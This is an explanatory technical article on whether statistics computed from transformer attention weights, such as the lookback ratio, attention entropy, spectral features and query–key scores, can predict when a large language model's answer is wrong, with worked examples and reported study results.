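# Attention statistics as a signal of model error

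## Attention weights, summary statistics and how error prediction is scored

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. Most of these models are transformers, which compute attention weights for every token. These weights are shares between 0 and 1 that set how much the token draws on each earlier token. Since about 2023, researchers have studied whether statistics computed from these weights can identify a wrong answer without a second model to check it. Their results conflict. Some found that simple statistics predict errors well, some found almost no relation, and others got useful results only after compressing whole tables of weights, training a classifier on them and adding other signals. Much of the conflict comes from differences in which statistic each study computed and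 how it measured success.

### How one attention head works

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, which is a stack of layers. After each layer the model holds one vector of numbers per token, the hidden state. Inside a layer sit several attention heads, which run in parallel. A head multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. For token i it takes the dot product of i's query with the key of each token j (large when the two vectors are long and point the same way) and divides by the square root of d, the number of entries in a query:

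s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

The division keeps the scores from growing too large. If the entries of both vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, the number of entries in each vector, so vectors with more entries tend to give scores of larger magnitude. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores make the gradients in the next step tiny, which would slow training.

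A model that writes from left to right must not use tokens that come later, so the head sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity. This is the causal mask. Then the softmax function turns the remaining scores into weights:

a(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / [exp s(i, 1) + exp s(i, 2) + … + exp s(i, i)]

The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so later tokens get a weight of 0. The denominator is the sum of all the numerators, so the weights of one token always sum to 1. Suppose the fourth token of a text has scores of about 1.95, 0, 0 and 0. The exponentials are about 7, 1, 1 and 1, their sum is about 10, and the weights are about 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The head then adds up the four value vectors in those proportions and passes the result on.

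Softmax never gives an earlier token a weight of exactly zero. Gonçalves, Treviso and Martins (2025), in *ADASPLASH*, use a replacement called entmax that can, but softmax remains the usual choice. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, complicates attention statistics more because each head has an extra learned term in the softmax denominator (*Affine-Scaled Attention*, 2026). The share that goes to this term belongs to no token, and the model discards it without rescaling the rest (*Heads of Security*, 2026). If the extra term were 10 in the example, the four weights would halve and sum to 0.5. Formulas that assume each row sums to 1 therefore need a correction.

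The rows for all tokens, stacked in order, form an attention map, a square table with zeros above the diagonal. Each head has its own matrices and therefore its own map. The original design had eight heads in every attention layer because a single head would have to average over patterns that several heads can keep separate. Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it produces 1,024 maps for one text. The size of each map grows with the square of the text's length, so the maps can take up a lot of storage.

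The numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads, along with the matching blocks of the matrix that combines their outputs, leaves the function the model computes unchanged. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) compared one attention statistic at each of the 1,024 head positions in Llama-2-7B with the same statistic at the same positions in Mistral-7B, which has the same layout, and found a correlation of 0.04. A classifier that uses the statistic at "layer 30, head 13" in Llama-2-7B has therefore learned almost nothing that applies to Mistral-7B.

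### Attention sinks

In most heads, a large part of the weight goes to a token that has little to do with the content, usually the first. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) named these tokens attention sinks. It reports that in texts of 4,096 tokens, more than half of the last token's attention often goes to the first token in all but the two lowest layers. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 80% of attention goes to the first token for a typical prompt in Llama 405B. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token need not be a special start marker to become a sink.

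*Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), sets out a common explanation for attention sinks. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its weight somewhere. The first token is suitable because its value vector is small, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the hidden state. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the model Gemma 7B that works this way. It attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise puts its weight on the start token. They also argue that sinks are useful because they limit how far information spreads between tokens. When they removed the start token from Gemma 7B, changing a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", disturbed the other tokens' hidden states much more than it did with the start token present.

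### Reducing a map to a few numbers

An attention statistic is any number computed from an attention map. The simplest ones record location, meaning how much weight falls on some chosen stretch of text. *Attention Satisfies* (2023) used the weight on "constraint" tokens, the words in a question that the answer has to fit, such as the film's name in a question about its director. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compared the prompt with the text the model had already written. Their lookback ratio is

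average weight per prompt token / (average weight per prompt token + average weight per new token)

and they computed it for every head at every step. The averages matter. Say that in the row 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 the first three tokens are prompt and the fourth is new. The share of weight on the prompt is 0.9, but the averages are 0.3 and 0.1, so the lookback ratio is 0.75. Readers should also check which way round a paper has it. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, print the same ratio with the new text on top, which gives 0.25. A trained classifier doesn't care, since it can flip a sign. A person comparing two tables might.

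Statistics of spread ignore where the weight lies and record only how concentrated it is. For a row of weights p₁ to pₙ the two usual ones are

Shannon entropy: H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

2-Rényi entropy: R = −log Σ pⱼ²

Both entropies are 0 when one token has all the weight and log n when all n tokens have equal weight. With natural logarithms, the example row gives H = 0.7 × 0.357 + 3 × 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.94. The squares sum to 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, so R is about 0.65. An even row of four would score 1.39 on both. Squaring gives large weights more influence, so R depends more than H on the 0.7 and less on the three small weights. Moving the 0.7 from the first token to the last changes neither entropy, but it lowers the share of weight on the prompt from 0.9 to 0.3.

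van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, starts from the opposite end and measures how far a row lies from an even one. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for an even reference of 1/n per token is

D = Σ pⱼ log(pⱼ / (1/n)) = Σ pⱼ log pⱼ + log n × Σ pⱼ = log n − H

The last step uses the fact that the weights sum to 1. For the example row, D = 1.39 − 0.94, about 0.45. At a fixed n, the divergence is a constant minus the entropy, so the two carry the same information. When n varies, rows with the same entropy can have different divergences. A row over 400 tokens with the same entropy of 0.94 has a divergence of about 5.05, since log 400 is 5.99. The causal mask makes n grow by one with each token, so averages of D over a long answer and a short one differ partly because of length.

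It also matters whether averaging comes before or after the entropy calculation. *Attention Head Entropy of LLMs Predicts Answer Correctness* (Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues, 2026) computes the 2-Rényi entropy of each row, then averages it over a section such as the question or the answer, keeping one number per head. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about images. It first averages the weights over all heads of a layer and over the answer tokens, then takes the Shannon entropy of the result across image patches and counts how many separate regions the strongest attention forms. Both papers report an entropy, but the quantities are different. For example, if two heads each put all their weight on a different token, each head has entropy 0, while the average of their weights has entropy 0.69.

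The diagonal of the attention map holds each token's attention weight on itself. In 2024, Sriramanan and colleagues introduced a score based on it, the log-determinant of the map divided by the text's length. The map has zeros above the diagonal, so its determinant is the product of the diagonal entries and, as *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) points out, the log-determinant is the sum of their logarithms. The fourth token of the example contributes log 0.1, or −2.30.

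Spectral statistics treat the map as a network in which tokens are points and weights are links, and use the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. Here again the zeros above the diagonal do most of the work, because the eigenvalues of such a matrix are its diagonal entries. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, use a matrix called the Laplacian. Its eigenvalue for token i is

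(average weight that i receives from itself and all later tokens) − (weight that i gives itself)

They sort these values within each head and keep the largest. The first part of each value is what the 2026 paper on sinks calls the sink score, so each eigenvalue is a token's sink score minus its self-attention. The first token can attend only to itself, so its self-weight is 1 and its eigenvalue can't be positive. This token is the strongest sink in the text, so the strongest sink tends to land at the bottom of the sorted list, and the values at the top come from other tokens.

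A topological variant converts each attention weight a into a distance 1 − a, connects the answer tokens to the prompt with the shortest possible tree, and uses the tree's total length as the summary statistic.

### Running a study

Studies all follow a similar procedure. Researchers ask a model a few thousand questions with known answers, record its answers and attention weights, and label each answer right or wrong. Then they test whether a statistic computed from the weights separates the right answers from the wrong ones. Ostmeier and colleagues, for instance, drew 50,000 training questions and between 4,183 and 17,944 test questions from each of three collections, which covered trivia, questions that need facts from several passages, and medical multiple choice.

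Labels come from a rule or from another model. Van Dijk matched the answer's text against a reference and, for school mathematics problems, compared only the final number. Binkowski and colleagues (2025) had a larger model sort answers into hallucinations (false or unsupported statements), non-hallucinations and unclear cases. Because a summary can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, Chuang and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the unsupported passages. They checked a sample of 70 summaries by hand and agreed with GPT-4o 97% of the time.

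One way to predict errors is to use a statistic as a raw score and treat answers past a threshold as suspect. This takes few labels or none, but someone has to decide whether high or low values suggest an error, and papers disagree on this. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* associates hallucination with higher values of the diagonal score. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) treats a weak diagonal as the warning sign, and picks a threshold for each layer on a validation set before testing with the best layer.

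The alternative is a probe, a small classifier trained to read correctness from the model's internal numbers. Nearly always it is logistic regression. With one statistic per head collected in a vector x, the probe computes

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

and training sets the weights w and the constant b to fit the labels. Many studies add a penalty that pushes most entries of w to zero, so that only a subset of heads remains.

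An attention score can predict errors much better when it is fed to a probe than when it is used raw. Binkowski and colleagues (2025) tested the diagonal score on three models and six question collections. Summed over heads and used raw, it reached an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. When they kept the values for each head separate and fed them to a probe, the range was 0.69 to 0.85. Summing probably destroys the signal because heads differ in how their scores relate to correctness. Ostmeier and colleagues find that high entropy counts towards correctness in some heads and against it in others, and say their theory does not fully explain why. A raw score's failure to predict errors therefore doesn't show that the attention maps contain no signal. However, the probe requires a set of labelled answers and is fitted to one model and one kind of question.

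### Measuring success

AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. If three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3, the correct answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1.0, and a value well below 0.5 means that the score separates the two groups but tends to rank wrong answers higher. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be compared across collections with different error rates, but it doesn't show how many false alarms a user would see. If 100 of 10,000 answers are wrong, a detector with an AUROC of about 0.85 could catch 67 of them while flagging 15% of the correct ones, which is 1,485 false alarms, or about 22 for every error it catches.

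Mann and colleagues report AUROC alongside point-biserial correlation, which is ordinary correlation where one of the two variables is a yes-or-no label:

r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p(1 − p))

M₁ and M₀ are the statistic's averages over correct and wrong answers, s is its standard deviation over all answers, and p is the share of correct answers. The correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. If right and wrong answers are equally common and the statistic follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, a correlation of 0.1 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.56, and 0.4 to about 0.73. A correlation near 0 rules out a steady trend in that one statistic, but errors could still gather at both extremes, or many statistics together could contain information about errors that none contains alone.

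Calibration measures how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the answers to which a probe gives an 80% chance of being right, about 80% should be right. Expected calibration error groups answers into bins by predicted probability and averages the gap between predicted and actual success rates across bins, weighted by bin size. Using 30 bins, Ostmeier and colleagues found errors typically below 0.17 for probes on internal features and often well below 0.10 for their own entropy probe. Good calibration doesn't imply good ranking. A probe that gives every answer the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. Good ranking doesn't imply good calibration either, since halving every probability from a well-calibrated probe leaves its ranking unchanged but makes its probabilities too low. Raw entropy has to be converted into a probability before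 its calibration can be measured.

All three measures treat the correctness label as the truth, but that label covers only the final answer. For example, a model might be asked how many pens there are in three boxes of four plus two loose pens. If it calculates 3 × 4 = 11 and then 11 + 2 = 14, the two errors cancel and the answer is labeled "right". If it reasons correctly but writes "fourteen" where the reference has "14", a strict text match labels the answer "wrong". In the medical collection, where each question has four options, a random guess is labeled "right" a quarter of the time.

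## Predicting errors from where attention goes

Attention heads are the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens; the other steps in each layer work on one token's hidden state at a time. If a question asks when the basketball player Kobe Bryant was born, the name can affect the answer only if some head carries information from the name towards the position where the answer begins. If every head gives the name almost no weight, the model can use little more than the fact that the question concerns a basketball player, and it will probably produce a wrong year. This is the best argument for predicting errors from attention, but it is incomplete. Information can also travel indirectly, from the name to a later word and from there to the end of the question, and the heads can attend fully to the name of a player whose birth year the model never learned. Only experiments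 can show how many errors come from missing attention.

### Attention to the words an answer has to fit

*Attention Satisfies* turned the argument into an error detector called SAT Probe. The researchers treated a factual question as a set of constraints. A request for a book that Ernest Hemingway wrote and that came out between 1923 and 1939 has two, and an answer is wrong if it breaks either. SAT Probe uses the attention maps at a single moment, when the model has processed the whole prompt and is about to write the first token of its answer. For each head it takes

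A = the largest a(T, c) over all constraint tokens c

where T is the last token of the prompt and a(T, c) is the weight T gives to c. The researchers took the largest weight because attention doesn't always land on the same part of a name. In "Kelly Oubre Jr." most of it falls on "Oubre" and very little on "Jr.". Llama-2 7B yields 1,024 such numbers per constraint and Llama-2 70B yields 5,120. A logistic regression turns them into a probability that the answer satisfies the constraint, and for questions with two constraints the method multiplies the two probabilities.

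The researchers tested Llama-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on about 44,000 questions from ten datasets. In seven datasets, each question has one constraint, such as the player in a question about a player's birth year. In the other three, each question has two, such as the first and last letters of a word the model must find.

*Attention Satisfies* first examines the relation between attention and accuracy without a probe. It sorts the basketball questions into five equal groups by how much the player's name added to the last token's hidden state, a measure that combines the attention weight with the size of the vector it multiplies. Llama-2 13B got 6% of the questions right in the lowest group and 65% in the highest, with nearly all of the rise in the top two groups. Llama-2 70B went from 31% to 91%. It was not obvious beforehand that accuracy would rise with this measure, since a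 model might have attended more to names it had trouble with.

The probe's scores are less impressive compared with the probability the model assigns to its own answer, usually called confidence. Unlike the probe, confidence needs no labels or training. The table gives the AUROC of both on the one-constraint collections.

| Question about | 7B, attention | 7B, confidence | 70B, attention | 70B, confidence |
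|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's birth year | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Football team's founding year | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Film's director | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Song's performer | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Headquarters location | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Citizenship | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Mother tongue | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

With the 13B model included, confidence beats the probe in 14 of 21 comparisons and ties it in one. The probe's six wins all come from the citizenship and mother tongue questions. On questions with two constraints, the probe beats confidence in six of nine comparisons, though its AUROC there is only 0.63 to 0.84. The two signals also make different mistakes. For Llama-2 7B on questions about Nobel Prize winners born in a given city, attention alone scores 0.66, confidence alone 0.65, and the two together 0.78.

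Unlike confidence, SAT Probe can show which constraint an answer probably breaks, though how well it does this varies by constraint. For Llama-2 13B on the word questions, it predicts whether the first letter is right with an AUROC of 0.93 and whether the last letter is right with an AUROC of 0.61. For the two smaller models, attention weights from the first half of the layers were enough to predict errors on most collections, so a system could stop halfway through computing an answer that is probably wrong.

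### Attention to the source text

Chuang and colleagues studied a different kind of error, in which the prompt contains the right facts, say in a news article, but the model still writes something the article doesn't support. Their detector, Lookback Lens, is based on the idea that this happens when the model attends too much to its own recent output and too little to the article. It uses the lookback ratio, which compares the average attention weight per prompt token with the average per generated token.

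Suppose a model is summarizing a 100-token article and has written 20 tokens so far. One head puts 0.9 of its weight on the article and 0.1 on the summary. The average weights per token are 0.9/100 = 0.009 and 0.1/20 = 0.005, so the lookback ratio is 0.009/0.014, or about 0.64. If the head split its weight evenly, the averages would be 0.005 and 0.025, and the ratio would be about 0.17. The ratio also rises as the summary grows, even if the head's split stays the same. An even split gives 0.5 once the summary is also 100 tokens long.

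Attention sinks cause another problem because the formula counts the first token as part of the prompt. A head that puts 0.8 on that token, 0.1 on the rest of the article and 0.1 on the summary also scores 0.64, although it takes almost nothing from the article. A probe can learn to ignore a head that always does this, but not one that does it only sometimes.

To train the probe, Chuang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-Chat summarize 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions with documents supplied. About half of the summaries and a third of the answers contained errors. For each passage, they averaged each head's ratio over the tokens and fitted a logistic regression to the 1,024 averages.

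Lookback Lens's results depend on how the text is divided into passages. Using the boundaries of the passages that GPT-4o had marked as unsupported, it had an AUROC of 0.91 on question answering and 0.89 on summaries, while a probe on the hidden states of layer 28 scored 0.91 and 0.83. A deployed detector doesn't have these boundaries, so the paper also tests a window of eight tokens. Lookback Lens then scored 0.87 and 0.85, against 0.97 and 0.95 for the hidden-state probe. These scores are for the task the probe was trained on, and on a new task Lookback Lens did better.

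The probe treats a high lookback ratio as a sign of error in some heads and of accuracy in others. Chuang and colleagues found that using both kinds of head worked better than using either kind alone. They suspect that the heads where a high ratio signals error help the model stay consistent with what it has already written. If so, the "right" tokens to attend to differ from head to head, and the simple form of the hypothesis needs amending.

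A further experiment used the probe to steer the model's writing. At each step, the model sampled eight continuations, each eight tokens long, and the system kept the one with the best Lookback Lens score. On 1,000 articles from a second news collection, the share of correct summaries rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. Steering with hidden-state probes trained on the same data produced no gain. The gain from Lookback Lens is stronger evidence than an AUROC, because a probe that had only learned to recognize difficult articles couldn't have distinguished between continuations of the same summary.

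### Attention to the previous token

Both of these probes need labelled answers. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2026) describes RAUQ (recurrent attention-based uncertainty quantification), which does not need them. The method started from an observation about Llama-3.1 8B. When asked what Henry VIII holds in a portrait, the model wrote "falcon", but the reference answer is gloves and a dagger. One head in layer 29 gave high weight to the preceding token throughout the answer, except at "falcon", where the weight dropped sharply. Most other heads did not show this pattern, and averaging over all heads in a layer largely hid the difference between right and wrong answers.

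RAUQ first picks one head in each layer, the one with the highest average weight on the preceding token over the whole answer. These are the "uncertainty-aware" heads. It then gives every answer token a confidence score c. For the first token, c is the probability P that the model assigned to it. For each later token i,

c(i) = α × P(i) + (1 − α) × a(i, i−1) × c(i−1)

where a(i, i−1) is the chosen head's weight on the preceding token and α is a constant, 0.2 for models without instruction tuning. The second term passes on the confidence of the previous token, in proportion to the attention it receives.

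Suppose three tokens each have a probability of 0.9, and the first has a score of c = 0.9. If the second puts an attention weight of 0.8 on the first, its score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.76. If the third also puts a weight of 0.8 on the token before it, it scores 0.66. If that weight drops to 0.1, it scores 0.24, even though its probability is the same. The drop also lowers the next token's score. A fourth token with a probability of 0.9 and a weight of 0.8 on the third would score 0.33 after the drop and 0.60 without it.

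The layer's uncertainty is the average of −log c over the answer's tokens. For the three tokens, it is 0.60 with the drop and 0.26 without it. RAUQ computes this for the middle third of the layers and keeps the highest value.

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested RAUQ on question answering, summarization and translation, with twelve datasets and nine models. Their main measure is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which is based on how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as one discards the most uncertain ones, up to half of the total. Discarding at random scores 0 and a perfect ordering scores 1. On Llama-3.1 8B, RAUQ averaged 0.41. Perplexity, which uses only the token probabilities and is what RAUQ becomes when α is 1, averaged 0.37. The gain over perplexity was similar on Gemma-2 9B, smaller on Falcon-3 10B and almost zero on Qwen-2.5 7B (0.335 against 0.331). Averaged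 over tasks and these four models, AUROC was 0.716 for RAUQ and 0.710 for perplexity.

So most of RAUQ's strength comes from the probabilities, and attention alone does badly in the same tests. The diagonal score of Sriramanan and colleagues had a PRR of 0.07 on Llama-3.1 8B, which rose to 0.10 without the prompt tokens and to 0.14 with RAUQ's choice of heads. For instruction-tuned models, the kind most people use, Vazhentsev and colleagues replaced the probability with a measure based on the entropy of the model's next-token predictions and set α to 0.9, which gives attention little weight. This version of RAUQ averaged 0.379, compared with 0.365 for plain token entropy.

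The drop at "falcon" may not be what makes the method work. When the researchers subtracted the head's recent average from each weight, so that the score responded to sudden drops, the PRR on Llama-3.1 8B fell from 0.41 with the absolute weight to 0.37. They suggest that a model that is making something up relies more on what usually comes next in text of that kind and less on the words just before, but they did not test this directly. Most of the wrong answers to which RAUQ gave low uncertainty were common misbeliefs, which a model can repeat fluently and with high probability.

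RAUQ only weakly supports the idea that errors come from neglecting the relevant tokens. It uses attention to the preceding token, which is singled out by its position and may be irrelevant, such as a comma.

The same researchers compared RAUQ with trained detectors, including Lookback Lens, on ten datasets. When trained on labeled examples from the task it was tested on, Lookback Lens had an average PRR of 0.495 with Llama-3.1 8B, ahead of RAUQ at 0.432. Sheeps, which uses hidden states, scored 0.511, and TAD, which uses attention and token probabilities, scored 0.538. On tasks absent from its training data, Lookback Lens scored well below RAUQ. The comparison did not include SAT Probe, and probably could not have, because an article to summarize has no constraint tokens of the kind SAT Probe uses.

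### Query–key products and "logic heads"

An attention weight depends on the competition. A token can match a query well and still get little weight because another token matches better. Tulchinskii, Voznyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Logical Consistency in Transformers via Query-Key Alignment*, avoid this by going back one step, to the product of query and key before the softmax. They gave models logic puzzles with premises about invented creatures, followed by a statement that is true or false. For each head they computed

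QK-score(answer) = q(answer) · k(end of statement)

once with "true" as the answer and once with "false", and took the higher score as the head's choice.

This choice can differ from the one that softmax weights would give. Suppose the query for "true" scores 2 with the statement and 4 with some other token, while the query for "false" scores 1 with the statement and 0 with the other token. "True" has the higher QK-score, 2 to 1. After the softmax, the statement's weight is 0.12 for "true" and 0.73 for "false", so "false" has the higher weight. Many models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on each token's position, which makes the weight depend on the distance between tokens. The QK-score omits this rotation, so it doesn't account for position.

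Tulchinskii and colleagues used 600 puzzles to find the best attention head and tested it on the rest. They compared it with the model's own output, meaning whichever of "true" and "false" had the higher probability. On puzzles that apply one rule five times in a row, the best head in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was right 84% of the time, compared with 63% for the output. On one-step puzzles the two were nearly equal, at 98% and 99%. In the base version of Llama-3.1 8B, however, the best head did worse than the output on the five-step puzzles, at 69% against 72%.

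Some heads chosen this way also work on other material, and the researchers call them logic heads. In the DeepSeek model, head 26 of layer 22 was 10 to 22 percentage points more accurate than the model's output on a second collection of puzzles, but only 1 to 4 points more accurate on a third, which had yes-or-no questions. Head 16 of the same layer was right just 24% to 34% of the time on the second collection. Guessing gives 50%, so that head carries a signal with the sign reversed.

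Tulchinskii and colleagues tested whether the model relies on these heads by switching off the ten best in Llama-3 8B. Accuracy on the simplest puzzles fell from 86.3% to 81.4%, while switching off ten random heads left it at 84.7% on average. When the puzzles included five irrelevant premises, switching off the best heads raised accuracy from 61.1% to 64.5%. The heads probably contribute to the reasoning, but the model can do most of it without them.

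A head that disagrees with the model's answer could serve as an error signal. *Think, Align, Select*, a follow-up by Obozov, Tulchinskii and colleagues, applies this idea to longer reasoning. They had Llama-3.1 8B write eight solutions to each problem and kept the problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. For each problem, they chose the solution whose last token had the highest QK-score with the end of the problem. On the mathematics collection MATH-500, this method picked a correct solution 53.8% of the time, against 32.0% when choosing by agreement among the solutions. With a head selected on a different collection, the figure dropped to 40.2%.

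The same work suggests that the signal is most useful when a model must answer without reasoning first. On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, the option indicated by one attention head in Qwen3-8B was correct 41% of the time, compared with 26% for the model's direct answer. When the model reasoned in writing first, both were correct about 36% of the time. The other two Qwen3 models showed the same pattern, but in Llama-3.1 8B and the two largest DeepSeek models, the head was still more accurate than the model's answer after written reasoning.

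### Marking the right tokens in advance

A method that measures attention to the right tokens requires someone to identify those tokens first. This requirement is strictest for SAT Probe, whose researchers built their questions from templates or took them from collections with a fixed form, so they knew where each constraint was. They left finding constraints in ordinary questions to later work. A simple program could find the film's name in "Who directed Titanic?", but it isn't clear which tokens would be the constraints in "Why did the Roman Republic fall?" Long answers are also difficult because SAT Probe measures attention just before the answer starts. A biography contains dozens of claims, each with its own constraints, and some of these appear only in sentences the model hasn't written yet.

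Lookback Lens needs only the boundary between prompt and answer, which the software running the model always has. Its use is limited by the assumption that the prompt contains the facts. If someone asks a trivia question without a document, the prompt contains nothing to check the answer against, and a high lookback ratio means only that the model attended to the question. If the document is wrong, a faithful summary of it is still labeled correct in the training data. The method therefore suits summarization and search-based question answering better than open conversation.

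RAUQ needs the same boundary and the token probabilities, so it applies to almost any text from a model whose internals are accessible. The QK-score needs one fixed token to stand for the statement and another for the answer. Choosing these tokens is easy in a true-or-false puzzle but more arbitrary in free text. The score also needs at least 400 or so labelled questions to find a good head, with a balance of true and false cases to avoid choosing a head that responds to the wording. For multiple-choice questions, *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) ranks heads without labels. Heads rank higher if they put a lot of attention on the answer options and don't always prefer the same one, and many of the most accurate heads rank highly on this measure.

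## Predicting errors from how attention is spread

Researchers can measure how evenly a head spreads its attention by computing an entropy for every row of every attention map. This works on any text, without first marking which tokens matter. High entropy could be linked to errors because of how the softmax assigns weight. If a head's query matches one key much better than the others, that key's token gets most of the weight. If no key matches well, the scores lie close together and the weight spreads out. For example, if someone asks who wrote a novel that the model has never encountered, the query of a head that normally attends to the title might not match any key strongly, and the head's entropy would be high.

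The argument doesn't hold for every head. A head can attend sharply to the wrong token, and some heads may be useful because they average over many tokens. A head that finds no match may also put its weight on the attention sink, which gives it low entropy. The same failure could therefore raise the entropy of one head and lower that of another. A trained probe can learn whether high or low entropy predicts error for each head.

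### One entropy per head

Ostmeier and colleagues tested this idea with a method called Head Entropy, which gives a probe each head's 2-Rényi entropy, averaged over the tokens of the question or the answer. If an answer has two tokens and a head's entropies for them are 0.65 and 0.08, the probe receives 0.37 for that head. Qwen3-1.7B yields 448 of these averages and Qwen3-32B yields 4,096. A penalized logistic regression selects the useful heads, so the researchers don't have to choose a layer or token position.

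In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, five models answered questions from TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that need facts from several passages) and MedMCQA (medical multiple choice). When Ostmeier and colleagues trained and tested the probe on the same dataset, its average AUROC was 0.88, and its probabilities were usually well calibrated. A later version added claim verification and competition mathematics, and the probe's average AUROC was 0.867. In the same tests, a probe on hidden states averaged 0.868 and Lookback Lens averaged 0.818.

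Average attention entropy ranked answers as well as hidden states did, which is the best evidence that the spread of attention is enough to predict errors. Hidden states carry much of what the model represents about a question, including its topic, while a head's average entropy doesn't record which tokens the head attended to. But entropy's AUROC fell to about 0.74 when the training questions came from a different collection.

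The table gives the entropy probe's AUROC for individual models in the later version, which has no HotpotQA figure for the largest one.

| Model | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | – | 0.86 |

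Model size makes little difference. The medical scores vary most, and part of the gap between the Llama models and the rest may come from malformed answers. When Ostmeier and colleagues made the models choose words more randomly, accuracy on the medical questions fell to 18% for Llama-3.1-8B and 12% for Qwen3-8B. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so many outputs probably named no valid option. Even with almost no randomness, Qwen3-8B got 39% right, against 50% for Llama-3.1-8B. If malformed outputs make up many of its errors, a probe could catch those errors without detecting anything about medicine.

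About 10,000 labelled answers were enough to train the probe, and more complex classifiers did about as well as logistic regression. The layers that contributed most were roughly 30% to 60% of the way up the model.

### Does higher entropy mean a larger Jacobian?

Ostmeier and colleagues base their case for using entropy on how training works. Training changes a head's scores in small steps. The Jacobian of the softmax is the table of derivatives for how much each weight changes when each score changes slightly. If the Jacobian is large, further training could still easily alter the attention pattern, so the pattern is not yet settled. A model's attention should be more settled on material it has learned well. If higher entropy means a larger Jacobian, then high entropy should go with errors.

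For a row of weights p₁ to pₙ, the entries of the Jacobian are

∂pᵢ/∂sᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

∂pᵢ/∂sⱼ = −pᵢpⱼ for j ≠ i

A table of numbers has no single size. The most familiar measure is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Its square is

‖J‖² = Σ pᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)² + Σ pᵢ²pⱼ² (second sum over i ≠ j)

The first sum expands to Σp² − 2Σp³ + Σp⁴. The second is (Σp²)² − Σp⁴. The fourth powers cancel, which leaves

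‖J‖² = Σp² − 2Σp³ + (Σp²)²

When attention is split evenly over n tokens, the squared norm of the Jacobian is 1/n − 1/n². It falls from 0.25 for two tokens to 0.1875 for four, while the entropy doubles from 0.69 to 1.39. For a hundred tokens, the squared norm is about 0.01. By this measure, higher entropy doesn't generally mean a larger Jacobian.

For some rows, the entropy and the squared norm rise together. Suppose one token has weight a and the rest is spread thinly over very many tokens. The squared norm is then close to a²(1 − a)². As a falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the entropy rises and the squared norm rises from 0.008 to 0.063. Below 0.5, the entropy keeps rising but the norm shrinks. Attention sinks often take more than half of the weight, so many rows in a real model may lie in the range where both rise.

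The later version of the paper uses a different measure, the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries:

tr J = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = 1 − Σp² = 1 − exp(−R)

The trace of the softmax Jacobian always rises with the 2-Rényi entropy R. It is 0.5 when attention is split evenly over two tokens and 0.75 when it is split evenly over four. The trace is a valid measure of the Jacobian's size because the Jacobian has no negative eigenvalues, so its trace equals its nuclear norm, a standard norm. The mathematical claim therefore holds for the trace. However, the trace can be calculated from R alone, so it gives no further information about the answer.

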